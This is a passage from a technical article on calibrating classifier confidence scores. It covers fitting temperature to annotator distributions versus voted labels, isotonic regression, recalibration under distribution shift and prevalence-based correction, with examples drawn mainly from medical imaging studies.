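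The reason lies in the log loss that engineers minimise when they fit the temperature. With a voted label, the loss on one input is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to that label. With the annotator distribution as the target, it is −Σₖ πₖ ln pₖ. For an image that 70% of experts call melanoma and 30% a mole, the two losses are:

| Probability given to melanoma | Loss against the voted label | Loss against the annotator distribution |
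|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.389 |

Against the voted label, more confidence is always better. Against the annotator distribution, 0.70 is best and 0.99 is by far the worst.

The same temperature applies to all inputs. Confident answers that contradict the voted label add heavily to the loss, so they raise the fitted temperature, while ambiguous inputs on which the network agrees with the vote lower it. Tao and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that fitting to voted labels gives a lower temperature than fitting to annotator distributions if the network's probability for the voted label exceeds the share of annotators who chose it. In the three-cluster example, the fitted temperature was 0.62, which raises confidence. For a larger network that classifies photographs, it was 2.03 with voted labels and 3.18 with annotator distributions.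 Both values lower confidence, but 2.03 does not lower it enough.

The error also provably grows with the entropy of the annotator distribution if the network's confidence does not depend on how divided the annotators are. This result would not fully apply to a network that gave lower scores to ambiguous images, but the error did grow in the networks tested. On photographs, the average gap between a network's confidence and the annotators' share rose from about 2% on nearly unanimous images to about 18% on the most disputed ones.

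### Results on photographs, sentences and skin images

Researchers usually measure this overconfidence on two datasets that record how human annotators split over each input. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. ChaosNLI has 100 labels for each of several thousand pairs of sentences. Its annotators decide whether the first sentence makes the second definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. In one pair, an elderly woman is making a design on a loom in the first sentence and sewing in the second. The annotators split 35, 34 and 31 across the three labels.

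Tao and colleagues tested two networks on each of these and on two sets of skin images, ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST. The table gives true-label ECE before recalibration and after temperature scaling with each kind of target.

| Dataset | Network | No recalibration | Fitted to voted labels | Fitted to annotator distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | ResNet-50 | 4.97% | 4.29% | 1.51% |
| CIFAR-10H | ViT-B/16 | 4.99% | 4.48% | 0.85% |
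| ChaosNLI | RoBERTa-Large | 27.79% | 10.55% | 3.22% |
| ChaosNLI | DeBERTa-v3 | 35.97% | 11.63% | 3.45% |
| ISIC 2019 | EfficientNet-B4 | 25.87% | 18.72% | 9.76% |
| ISIC 2019 | ViT-S/16 | 21.28% | 17.04% | 7.10% |
| DermaMNIST | ResNet-18 | 34.56% | 22.25% | 5.13% |
| DermaMNIST | ViT-S/16 | 37.55% | 24.65% | 3.29% |

Ordinary temperature scaling reduced true-label ECE in all eight cases, unlike in the three-cluster example, where it did harm. These networks started out so overconfident that even a temperature that was too low helped. But ordinary scaling still left two to eight times as much error as temperature scaling with annotator distributions.

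Dirichlet calibration is more flexible than temperature scaling because it fits a matrix instead of a single temperature. But when the researchers fitted it to voted labels, it had a higher true-label ECE than temperature scaling in seven of the eight cases. The choice of labels evidently mattered more than the choice of method.

The annotator distributions for the skin images are synthetic. Neither dataset includes individual readers' diagnoses, so Tao and colleagues generated the distributions from a table of how often dermatologists confuse one condition with another. For ISIC 2019, they drew nine artificial opinions per image. Every image with the consensus label "melanoma" had the same probabilities (73% melanoma, 14% mole and the rest other conditions), regardless of how clear the picture was.

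With an average agreement of 75% among dermatologists, a network that reproduced every consensus label with full confidence would have a true-label ECE of about 25% by construction. The high figures for skin images therefore partly reflect the assumed rate of disagreement. They also cannot show whether a network is overconfident on the particular lesions dermatologists disagree about, which a clinic would want to know. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute figures need careful interpretation, but expect the ranking of the methods to hold.

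Little real reader data exists. Tao and colleagues suggest VinDr-CXR, in which three radiologists read each of 15,000 chest X-rays, and the CheXpert test set, which has five radiologists per case. Another candidate is SCIN, a public set of skin photographs that patients took themselves. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) started from 716 SCIN cases that three dermatologists had reviewed. All three considered the images good enough to grade in 318 cases, but the researchers could reconstruct three separate lists of diagnoses for only 78 of those. These 78 were more ambiguous on average than the 240 excluded.

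### The soft-label calibration gap

A second study measured the cost of voted labels with the Brier score. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), Dogah computes the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the annotators' shares, summed over the labels and averaged over the inputs. The soft-label calibration gap is the difference between two such scores:

Gap = Brier(T fitted to hard labels) − Brier(T fitted to annotator distributions)

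"Hard" labels are single labels, such as those chosen by vote. A positive gap means that fitting the temperature to hard labels left an avoidable error. Dogah tested three network sizes on CIFAR-10H and three on each of two parts of ChaosNLI, and the gap was positive in all nine configurations.

| Data | Smallest network | Middle network | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
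| ChaosNLI, SNLI part | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.053 |
| ChaosNLI, MNLI part | 0.134 | 0.119 | 0.074 |

The average gap was 0.079 for language and 0.003 for vision, a ratio of about 28 when calculated from the unrounded values. The gap was also positive in all nine configurations when Dogah used isotonic regression instead of temperature scaling.

CIFAR-10H covers a whole test set of mostly clear photographs, whereas ChaosNLI consists of sentence pairs on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed. The comparison is therefore between ordinary images and unusually hard sentences, and it does not show that ambiguity matters little in images. A set of skin lesion images could well be closer to ChaosNLI.

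Part of the language gap probably comes from differences between the sentences used to fit the two temperatures. Dogah fitted the hard-label temperature on a separate validation set and the annotator-distribution temperature on half of the ChaosNLI test cases. In five of the six language configurations, the annotator-distribution temperature also gave the lower ECE against hard labels, which should not usually happen if the choice of label were the only difference. Tao and colleagues fitted both temperatures on ChaosNLI, with different networks from Dogah's, and their Brier scores imply gaps of only 0.017 and 0.020. On CIFAR-10H, the gaps are similar in both studies, at 0.002 to 0.004.

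Those small gaps in Brier score on vision tasks are also compatible with the much larger differences in true-label ECE, because the Brier score squares each error. An overconfidence of 0.04 adds only 0.0016 for the top label.

There is only weak evidence for Dogah's expectation that the gap grows with the size of the network. On photographs, the gap grew only in the third decimal place. On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, the larger networks were also less accurate (53% for the largest, against 75% for the smallest), so size was not the only difference between them. On the MNLI part, the larger networks had smaller gaps. The largest network had about 340 million parameters, far fewer than today's leading models.

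### Distances, groups and abstention rates

True-label ECE averages over many inputs. To find out which inputs a model is overconfident on, testers can compare its probabilities with the annotators' shares one input at a time. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, propose the total variation distance:

distance(x) = ½ Σₖ |pₖ(x) − πₖ(x)|

For model C on the melanoma images, this is ½ × (0.29 + 0.29) = 0.29. A second measure is the entropy of the model's probabilities minus the entropy of the annotator distribution. A negative result means that the model's probabilities are less spread out than the annotators' labels. For model C, it is 0.06 − 0.61 = −0.55. A third measure is how often the model ranks all the labels in the same order as the annotators do.

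A model can look worse by these distances than by ECE. When Baan and colleagues applied temperature scaling to RoBERTa, a language model, its ordinary ECE on part of ChaosNLI fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Scaling reduced the number of very large errors, but also the number of sentence pairs on which the model matched the annotators almost exactly. Baan and colleagues used a model that drew its probabilities from 20 of the 100 human votes as a realistic upper limit on performance, and RoBERTa was far from it both before and after scaling.

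Pavlovic and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₖ πₖ ln(πₖ/pₖ), which penalises a model heavily for giving almost no probability to a label that many people chose. For model C it is 0.78. They also report results separately for images on which all annotators agreed and images on which at least one differed, so that many easy images cannot hide poor results on the hard ones. Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) used such a split for hate speech in *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*. They found that a model trained on voted labels was usually highly confident even about posts on which its annotators disagreed, whether or not its answer matched the vote.

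Accuracy is less informative on inputs whose labels are disputed. According to *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), when the reference answers are very uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. One model's lead on the most disputed images is therefore weak evidence that it is the better model if the reference answers were decided by vote.

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, calibrated it on voted labels for skin conditions, aiming to cover 72% of cases. Coverage was about 10 percentage points lower when measured against individual experts' labels. This result comes from real dermatologists' diagnoses and is consistent with the synthetic skin results.

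For models that can decline to answer, testers can compare how often the model abstains with how often people think it should. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026), in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, gave ten models a video, a sound recording and a text about the same thing, such as a barking dog. They then replaced none, one, two or all three of these with material about something else. Their abstention calibration error is

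ACE = ¼ Σₖ |Aₖ − Aₖ*|

where k runs from 0 to 3 replaced sources, Aₖ is the model's abstention rate and Aₖ* is the rate that human annotators considered right. People favoured abstaining in at most 4% of cases with two replacements and in about 98% with three. If a model abstained in 20% and 50% of those cases and otherwise matched people, its error would be (16 + 48)/4 = 16 percentage points.

The models generally abstained too often with two replacements and too rarely with three. Their confidence stayed between about 60% and 100%, even when all three sources conflicted. Newer versions have replaced several of these models, including Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4o-mini. The measure is useful for products that do not report confidence scores, because it does not need them. However, a model can match the human abstention rate at each level while abstaining on the wrong cases.

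### Is ECE meaningless when annotators disagree?

Baan and colleagues object to using ECE on ambiguous data because calibration in the usual sense requires each answer to be right or wrong. They imagine an oracle that reports the annotator distribution for every input. Its top label is always the annotators' most common choice, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is lower because people disagree. On part of ChaosNLI, the oracle had an ECE of 0.25, worse than RoBERTa's 0.14, even though no model could match the annotator distribution more closely.

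The objection holds for voted-label ECE. Tao and colleagues reply that true-label ECE avoids it, and they are right about the oracle. If 70% of annotators chose the oracle's top label, the oracle's confidence in that label is 70%, and a randomly drawn annotator label will match it 70% of the time.

Like ordinary ECE, though, true-label ECE can be 0 for a model that gives every input the same average score. Suppose annotators agree unanimously on half the images and split 70 to 30 on the other half. A model that gives 0.85 to every image has a true-label ECE of 0, but its average total variation distance is 0.15 because it is underconfident on the clear images and overconfident on the disputed ones. To detect overconfidence on ambiguous inputs, testers therefore need a measure for individual inputs, or at least separate results for clear and disputed ones.

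### Does disagreement come from the image or the annotators?

Annotators may also disagree because some are careless, inexperienced or confused by the labelling software. A model whose probabilities matched the share of annotators who chose each label would then be underconfident on clear images.

Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, separate annotation uncertainty, which more or better annotators would reduce, from inherent uncertainty, which comes from limited evidence in the image. Because the observed vote shares are inexact, their method generates many distributions that could plausibly have produced the same votes, with a setting for how much to trust the annotators, and measures how often the same label ranks first. On CIFAR-10H, the top label was less than 99% certain for 178 of the 10,000 images. Each image had about 50 annotators,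 so carelessness is unlikely to explain most of these cases, and the images themselves are probably ambiguous.

In the main case study, on skin conditions, a large part of the dataset had uncertain labels. Measured accuracy changed by several percentage points depending on how far the researchers trusted the dermatologists, enough to affect which model a buyer would choose. The researchers concede that it is hard to tell how much of a disagreement comes from the annotators and how much from the image. Veteran dermatologists in the study by Cino and colleagues also disagreed on the difficult images, so experience alone does not remove disagreement.

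### Why not wait for the biopsy?

The share of dermatologists who think a lesion is melanoma is only indirect evidence of whether the patient has cancer. If 70% of experts say "melanoma", the actual frequency of melanoma among such lesions could be 40% or 95%. Cino and colleagues call examining tissue under a microscope the gold standard for diagnosis. Testers who have those results do not need a distribution of annotators' labels. They can check whether 70% of the lesions that a model scores at 0.7 turn out to be melanoma, so ordinary ECE is well defined even if the images are ambiguous.

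Stutz, Roy and colleagues answer that doctors usually cannot establish a patient's actual condition, because the necessary tests are invasive and expensive. Doctors also mainly biopsy lesions that look suspicious, so a test set with only biopsied lesions does not represent the people who come to a clinic.

The objection is still a good reason to prefer confirmed outcomes where they exist for a representative group of patients. Where they don't, the distribution of annotators' labels is a better reference than a vote because it preserves the experts' doubt, although it cannot correct an error that most of them share.

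### How many annotations does each case need?

One annotation per case is enough to fit a single temperature, provided it comes from a randomly chosen annotator rather than a vote. Tao and colleagues fitted ResNet-50's temperature on 5,000 CIFAR-10H images with one random label each. True-label ECE was 1.53%, compared with 1.51% using the full label distributions. Across all eight combinations of dataset and network, the difference was at most 0.6 percentage points. The noise in individual labels averages out over thousands of images.

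Judging a single image takes many more experts. The following table shows what happens when testers ask only a few experts about an image that 70% of all experts would label "melanoma" and 30% "mole".

| Annotators | Standard error of the melanoma share | Chance that all agree | Chance that the vote goes to "mole" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 | 37% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 17% | 16% |
| 9 | 0.15 | 4% | 10% |
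| 51 | 0.06 | Almost 0 | About 0.1% |

With three readers, as in many medical datasets, more than a third of such images would look unanimous. Testers would classify them as clear, and the entropy of their labels would be 0. Khurana and colleagues likewise consider the usual three to five annotations too few for a model to learn what the crowd thinks of an individual text, and they use datasets with about 100 annotations per text.

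The total variation distance can give overconfident models better scores when annotations are scarce. With one label per image, the expected distance on the melanoma images is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, which is lowest at p = 1. Model C would score 0.30 and model D 0.42, although model D matches the experts. The Brier score and log loss are proper scoring rules, so they avoid this problem even with one random label per image.

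The form of the question also affects how many annotators are needed. Pavlovic and colleagues asked each annotator to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for all ten digits instead of naming one, so six people could express more doubt than if each had picked a single digit. Baan and colleagues recommend collecting many annotations for at least a small test set, but do not specify how many. Having 50 readers label each of 200 images takes 10,000 labels, the same number as labeling 10,000 images once to fit a temperature.

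## Can a model be chosen for accuracy and calibrated afterwards?

If the most accurate model on offer is badly overconfident, a buyer can still choose it and correct its confidence scores later, because recalibration is quick and poor discrimination is much harder to fix. This works well if the buyer has enough labelled cases from the place where the model will be used. It can fail when conditions change, when a disease is rarer than it was in the development data, or when the product does not display its scores.

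### The case for accuracy first

Temperature scaling takes very little computation. Guo and colleagues found the best temperature in about ten steps of a standard optimiser, which took a fraction of a second. Engineers can fit the temperature on the held-out cases they already use to tune the network. Scaling also leaves every answer unchanged, so the accuracy that a hospital measured beforehand still holds.

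Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, can change which model looks better calibrated. On CIFAR-100, it cut the expected calibration error of a 110-layer ResNet from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of the less accurate LeNet from 4.9% to 2.0%. Anyone who had picked LeNet for its calibration before scaling would have given up accuracy for an advantage that disappeared once both models were scaled.

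Gao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Confidence Calibration in Deep Learning*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 in four ways, varying the loss function and whether they blended pairs of training images. Accuracy stayed between 93.0% and 93.8%, but ECE ranged from 1.2% to 27.9%. After temperature scaling, all four versions had an ECE between 0.65% and 1.66%.

Adjusting a model's scores cannot fix poor discrimination, because a tumour and a harmless scar that had the same score will still share a score afterwards. Telling them apart takes a better network, more training data or another scan.

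Recalibration can correct model A's overconfidence in the invented example from the first section. With two labels, a temperature of 1.88 lowers the model's constant confidence from 0.99 to 0.92, which matches its accuracy. Model B was already perfectly calibrated.

| Measure | A before | A after | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.920 | 0.920 | 0.890 |
| ECE | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.0785 | 0.0736 | 0.0835 |
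| Log loss | 0.378 | 0.279 | 0.288 |

B's lead on log loss came only from A's exaggerated scores. After recalibration A leads on every measure except ECE, where they tie.

However, A's scores still don't distinguish the scans it got wrong from those it got right. Recalibration cannot improve refinement, the part of a proper score that remains after calibration error is removed, and accuracy is only a rough guide to refinement.

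### Refine, then calibrate

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, make this argument precise. Let f be a model, let g be any function that changes its probabilities, and let Risk be the expected log loss or another proper score. They prove that

refinement error of f = min over g of Risk(g applied to f)

calibration error of f = Risk(f) − min over g of Risk(g applied to f)

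Calibration error is therefore the improvement that perfect recalibration would bring.

Berta and colleagues apply this to early stopping. A network trains over many passes through its training images, called epochs, and engineers usually keep the version from the epoch with the lowest loss on validation data. Berta and colleagues found that the two parts of the loss reach their lowest points at different epochs. In image networks, calibration error often starts to rise while refinement is still improving, so the version with the lowest total loss has neither the best calibration nor the best refinement. They recommend fitting a temperature after every epoch, keeping the epoch with the lowest validation loss after that correction, and recalibrating the chosen version at the end.

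A simplified case with two labels and normally distributed data shows why calibration error and refinement error need not fall together. In this case, a model's expertise measures how closely it matches the best possible way of separating the labels, and its confidence level measures how extreme its probabilities are. The error rate and the refinement error depend only on expertise, while the model is calibrated when its confidence level equals its expertise. Training does not always make the two equal, but in this setting adjusting the temperature always can.

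To test the recommendation, Berta and colleagues trained two networks ten times on each of three image collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The table gives the average log loss on test images. They applied temperature scaling to every version at the end, so the columns differ only in how they chose the epoch.

| Data | Network | Lowest log loss | Highest accuracy | Lowest log loss after scaling |
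|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 0.123 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 1.015 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| SVHN | WideResNet | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

The gains over the usual practice are modest, at most about 4%, and on SVHN they are within the variation between runs. Picking the epoch by accuracy was a decent choice on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but never the best. It did worse on the 65 larger of 196 tabular datasets, where it often left a poor log loss even after temperature scaling. The benefit of the recommended rule became clear only at about 10,000 cases, of which 1,600 were used for validation.

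These experiments compare versions of one network rather than competing products, but the theorem applies to both. It supports a revised form of the accuracy-first argument, in which the buyer picks the model with the lowest log loss or Brier score *after* recalibration.

With three or more labels, temperature scaling can change how cases rank by confidence, although every answer stays the same. Suppose one image has the logits 2, 1 and −10, and another has 2, 0 and 0. Their confidence scores are 0.73 and 0.79. At a temperature of 2 they become 0.62 and 0.58, which reverses their order. A clinic that refers the cases with the lowest confidence scores to a doctor should therefore check the ranking again after scaling.

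### Isotonic regression and other corrections

A single temperature can only make all of a model's probabilities less extreme or all of them more extreme. If a two-label model is overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 0.6, no temperature will correct both.

Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each score with an observed frequency of correct predictions, subject to the rule that a higher old score never gets a lower new one. Suppose there are 100 held-out cases at each of the scores 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the model is right on 58, 72, 66 and 85 of them, respectively. The frequency falls from 0.72 to 0.66 between the second and third groups, which breaks the rule, so the method merges those groups and gives both the average, 0.69. The new scores are 0.58, 0.69, 0.69 and 0.85, and a user can no longer tell the cases originally scored at 0.7 from those scored at 0.8. In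 practice, the method works on individual cases instead of ready-made groups.

More flexible methods also need more data. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, isotonic regression left an ECE of 5.0%, compared with 1.3% for temperature scaling. Matrix scaling, which recombines all the logits, raised ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%. With 100 labels, it had to fit more than 10,000 parameters to 5,000 held-out images. Guo and colleagues also found that methods that adjust each label separately tend to change some answers and lower accuracy. Isotonic regression usually works this way when there are more than two labels. Later versions avoid changing answers by fitting one increasing function for all labels.

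### Does accuracy bring calibration with it?

A model chosen for accuracy would need little calibration afterwards if the most accurate models were also the best calibrated. The evidence on whether they are has changed with each generation of networks. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that larger and more accurate networks tended to be more overconfident. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues examined 180 image models from 16 families and found that this trend had not continued. Some of the newest models, such as the Vision Transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

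Minderer and colleagues also found differences in calibration between model families that remained after temperature scaling. Neither a model's size nor the amount of data in its initial training fully explained them. For one network, increasing that data from 1.3 million to 300 million images left the ECE after scaling at about 0.018. Minderer and colleagues suspect that the architecture, or how the network's layers process an image, matters. Within most families, the larger models were still more accurate and slightly worse calibrated.

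Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found another pattern in later models. They compared newer networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with older ones (ResNet, ViT and the Swin Transformer) on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They used 10% of the validation images to fit each correction and the rest to test it.

The newer networks were more accurate but had higher calibration errors, this time because they were underconfident. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of the images with an ECE of 0.094, while ViT was right on 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling lowered ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and ViT's to 0.021, which made ConvNeXt better on both accuracy and calibration. A buyer who compared only the raw scores would have seen a trade-off between the two. Temperature scaling hardly changed the Swin Transformer's calibration, so it doesn't work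 equally well on every network. Isotonic regression and a method that fits smooth curves did better than temperature scaling on all six networks.

### Recalibrated models on degraded photographs

Hekler and colleagues then tested the same models on 97 altered or newly collected versions of ImageNet. Ninety-five covered 19 kinds of damage, such as blur, snow and compression, each at five levels of severity. The other two were ImageNet-V2, new photographs gathered by the original method, and ImageNet-A, photographs chosen because an older network got them wrong. The researchers kept the corrections they had fitted on ordinary ImageNet photographs, as a hospital or carmaker would have to do if conditions changed without warning.

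Without any recalibration, the older networks became more overconfident as the damage increased, while the newer ones became better calibrated even though they made more mistakes. On ImageNet-V2, the newer networks' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older networks rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Distribution shift usually raises a model's confidence relative to its accuracy, which cancels part of the original calibration error if the model is underconfident.

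Recalibration removes this accidental margin of safety, because temperature scaling on clean photographs raises an underconfident model's scores, and the higher scores are no longer justified if accuracy then falls. Recalibration helped the newer networks at the two mildest levels of damage, but the benefit then shrank quickly. For EVA, temperature scaling increased ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level and by 0.034 at the fifth, and the more complicated methods also did harm at those levels. Recalibration hurt EVA even on ImageNet-V2, a fairly mild shift. It helped ConvNeXt on ImageNet-V2 but hurt it on ImageNet-A.

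These results give reason for caution about the correction, but they do not favour the older networks. ResNet and ViT improved with recalibration on both sets of new photographs, yet their ECE remained higher than that of the newer networks.

### Recalibration on medical images

In tests on medical images, the more accurate networks also tended to be better calibrated, the reverse of the result on ImageNet's photographs. Hekler and colleagues took four of the architectures, already trained on ImageNet, and trained them further on four medical datasets: 780 breast ultrasound images, 5,586 chest X-rays of children, 10,015 images of skin lesions and 109,309 retinal scans. ResNet and ConvNeXt, which analyse an image by combining small neighbouring regions, were more accurate and better calibrated than ViT and BEiT on all four.

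Recalibration helped about as much on skin lesions as on photographs, but less on the other three datasets. The methods that worked best on ImageNet were not the best on these datasets, where temperature scaling was among the most reliable. The breast images had to be used for training, fitting the correction and testing, so the figures for that dataset must be very noisy.

The newer networks' calibration was also less robust on skin images than on photographs. When Hekler and colleagues damaged the skin images, calibration error rose with the number of mistakes in all four networks. They infer that the robustness on photographs came from extensive training on similar images, not from the architecture. ConvNeXt still had the lowest calibration error on the damaged skin images, and they recommend it where reliable scores matter. Their study did not vary architecture and training separately,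 so it cannot establish the cause. The newest of the six networks dates from 2023.

### A reversal on ultrasound images

An audit of ultrasound models shows how comparing raw scores can mislead a buyer. In *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a complicated network with several specialised components was worth using over simpler ones of similar size. Some networks minimised ordinary log loss in training. Others used evidential training, in which the network estimates how much evidence it has for each label and should learn to indicate when its predictions are uncertain.

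The main dataset had 4,403 images from five groups of organs, with ten labels, and a second had 16,520 images from three groups. The researchers trained each design ten times and fitted a separate temperature for every trained network. To fit the temperatures, they used 219 images from the main dataset and 828 from the second, and they did not use these images for training or testing. The table shows the averages for the designs that allow the clearest comparison.

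| Dataset | Network and training | ECE before | ECE after | Log loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Simple, log loss | 0.078 | 0.031 | 0.376 |
| Main | Simple, evidential | 0.057 | 0.044 | 0.443 |
| Main | Complex, log loss | 0.085 | 0.029 | 0.373 |
| Main | Complex, evidential | 0.051 | 0.039 | 0.427 |
| Second | Simple, log loss | 0.017 | 0.009 | 0.087 |
| Second | Simple, evidential | 0.048 | 0.013 | 0.109 |
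| Second | Complex, evidential | 0.057 | 0.013 | 0.137 |

On the main dataset, networks with evidential training looked better calibrated than those with ordinary training before temperature scaling, but worse after each network was scaled with its own temperature. On the second dataset, the networks with ordinary training were better calibrated both before and after scaling.

The test set for the main dataset had only 880 images, and small samples bias ECE upward, which could account for much of an ECE of 0.03. Log loss doesn't have that bias, and after scaling it was also better for the networks with ordinary training. Even before scaling, those networks were better at giving their own mistakes low confidence, so the networks with better raw ECE had scores that were less useful for finding errors. The differences in how well the networks classified the images were too small to show which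 were better.

The public image collections had no patient identifiers, so images of the same patient may have been in both the training and test sets. This would make all the figures look better than they would in a clinic.

### Comparing candidates on equal terms

A buyer comparing models should fit a separate temperature for each one on the same held-out cases, then compare log loss or Brier scores on other cases. Using one temperature for all of them would be unfair because a value that corrects an overconfident model makes an underconfident one even less confident. Correcting only some of the models would also be unfair. Minderer and colleagues recommend temperature scaling in such comparisons because it removes simple over- or underconfidence, which can hide more lasting differences between models.

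The raw scores are still worth recording because doctors will see them if the vendor doesn't allow any adjustment. Under severe shift, they may also be more reliable than the adjusted scores, as they were for EVA.

This kind of comparison leaves fewer labelled cases for evaluation, since some are needed to fit the correction. This matters little when the correction is a single temperature. Berta and colleagues found that fitting and evaluating a temperature on the same validation cases chose training epochs as well as a method that kept the two separate, perhaps because one parameter is unlikely to overfit much. Reusing cases this way would not be safe with isotonic regression. If the cases are ambiguous, the buyer should fit the temperature to individual annotators' labels instead of labels decided by vote.

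### When conditions change

A fitted temperature is specific to one model and one kind of data. Song and colleagues tested the complex evidential networks from their main dataset on 648 breast images from another source, keeping the old temperatures. The networks nearly always recognised the organ, but correctly classified the tissue as benign or malignant only about 60% of the time. Temperature scaling raised the average ECE slightly, from 0.183 to 0.194.

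Gao and colleagues had more mixed results with lung scans. They trained a network on a large US screening trial and tested it on patients from two other cohorts. ECE was 1.7% on the trial data, 10.1% in the first outside cohort and 12.6% in the second. Scaling with a temperature fitted on the trial data reduced the outside figures to 6.7% and 6.5%. But when they trained the network with a different loss function, the same scaling raised ECE in the first outside cohort from 11.1% to 13.5%.

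The outside cohorts had only 96 and 155 patients, though. Even a perfectly calibrated two-label model would have an ECE of about 7% on 96 patients if its scores were spread evenly over the five bins it can fill. Some of the apparent deterioration is therefore sampling bias, and it isn't possible to tell reliably from these results whether the old temperature helped.

The most reliable remedy is to fit a new temperature on labelled cases from the new setting. Labelling those cases may require expert readers, biopsies or months of follow-up. A hospital can plan for this when it replaces a scanner, but a car that drives into fog has no time to collect labels. Engineers could instead include degraded images in the held-out data, but the resulting temperature would not suit either clean or degraded images perfectly.

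Another option is to detect unfamiliar images and withhold the model's scores for them. This detection must be tested separately, because good calibration on familiar images doesn't guarantee that it will work. Song and colleagues measured how well low confidence separated fetal scans, a type absent from the networks' training, from familiar scans. The simple network with ordinary training reached an AUROC of 0.936, against 0.960 for the complex evidential network, which was less well calibrated. With lung scans as the unfamiliar images, the simple network scored slightly higher, at 0.933 against 0.920.

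### When a disease is rarer or more common

Cancer was also less common in the lung study's trial data, at 11% of patients, than in each outside cohort, where about half had it. Such a difference alone is enough to spoil calibration.

Suppose developers calibrate a model on 10,000 patients, half of whom have cancer. The model gives a probability of 0.80 to 1,600 of the 5,000 patients with cancer (32%) and to 400 of the 5,000 without it (8%). Of these 2,000 patients, 80% have cancer, so the score is correct. A screening clinic then uses the model on 10,000 people, 2% of whom have cancer. If tumours and healthy tissue look the same as before, the model gives 0.80 to 64 of the 200 people with cancer and to 784 of the 9,800 without it. Only 64 of these 848 people, or 7.5%, have cancer.

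Bayes' rule gives the general correction. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability divided by one minus the probability. If r is the old prevalence and q the new one, then

new odds = old odds × [q/(1 − q)] / [r/(1 − r)]

A score of 0.80 means odds of 4. At a prevalence of 2%, the new odds are 4 × (0.02/0.98) / (0.5/0.5) = 0.082, which is a probability of 7.5%, as before.

| Score calibrated at 50% prevalence | Actual risk at 10% prevalence | Actual risk at 2% prevalence |
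|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.075 |
| 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The model's AUROC is the same in all three settings, so a buyer who looks only at discrimination will not notice the problem.

Temperature scaling cannot make this correction. With two labels, it leaves a probability of 0.50 unchanged at any temperature, but the correct value here is 0.02. Adding the same number to every patient's logit does correct it, and in this case the number is ln(0.02/0.98), or about −3.9. Berta and colleagues also note that imbalanced data call for an intercept as well as a temperature.

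This correction needs no newly labelled scans, only the old and new prevalence, but the clinic has to know its own prevalence fairly well. If it assumes 4% when the true figure is 2%, it will turn a score of 0.80 into a risk of 14% instead of 7.5%. The calculation also assumes that only the prevalence has changed. Screening tends to find smaller and earlier tumours than a hospital sees in patients with symptoms, so a model may give them lower scores. In that case, the clinic needs labelled cases of its own to fit both an intercept and a slope.

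### When there are too few local labels

How many cases a clinic needs depends on what it wants to correct. Temperature scaling mainly adjusts a model's overall level of confidence. If a model is around 80% accurate, 219 images, the size of Song and colleagues' main dataset, are enough to estimate that accuracy only to within about five percentage points. That is precise enough to correct gross overconfidence but not to choose between two nearly calibrated models.

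For a rare disease, the precision of a prevalence estimate depends more on the number of sick patients than on the total number scanned. If a clinic finds 10 cancers in 500 scans, its prevalence is probably between about 1.1% and 3.7%, so the corrected risks could be off by almost a factor of two. To estimate the prevalence to within about 20% of its value, the clinic would need around 100 cancers, or about 5,000 scans.

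Fitting the temperature can also fail on small samples. If a model is right on every held-out case, log loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, which pushes every confidence score towards 1. Berta and colleagues prevent this by mixing the model's probabilities with equal probabilities for every label, giving the equal probabilities a weight of 1/(N + 1) for N held-out cases. With 50 cases and two labels, this caps confidence at about 0.99.

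With few labels, a correction with one or two parameters is better than a flexible curve. Hospitals with similar patients and scanners can pool their cases, although this brings back the problem of shift if the hospitals are less alike than they seem. A hospital can also start with a rough correction and refit it as diagnoses come in, but it has to treat the scores as provisional until then.

### When the model gives no scores

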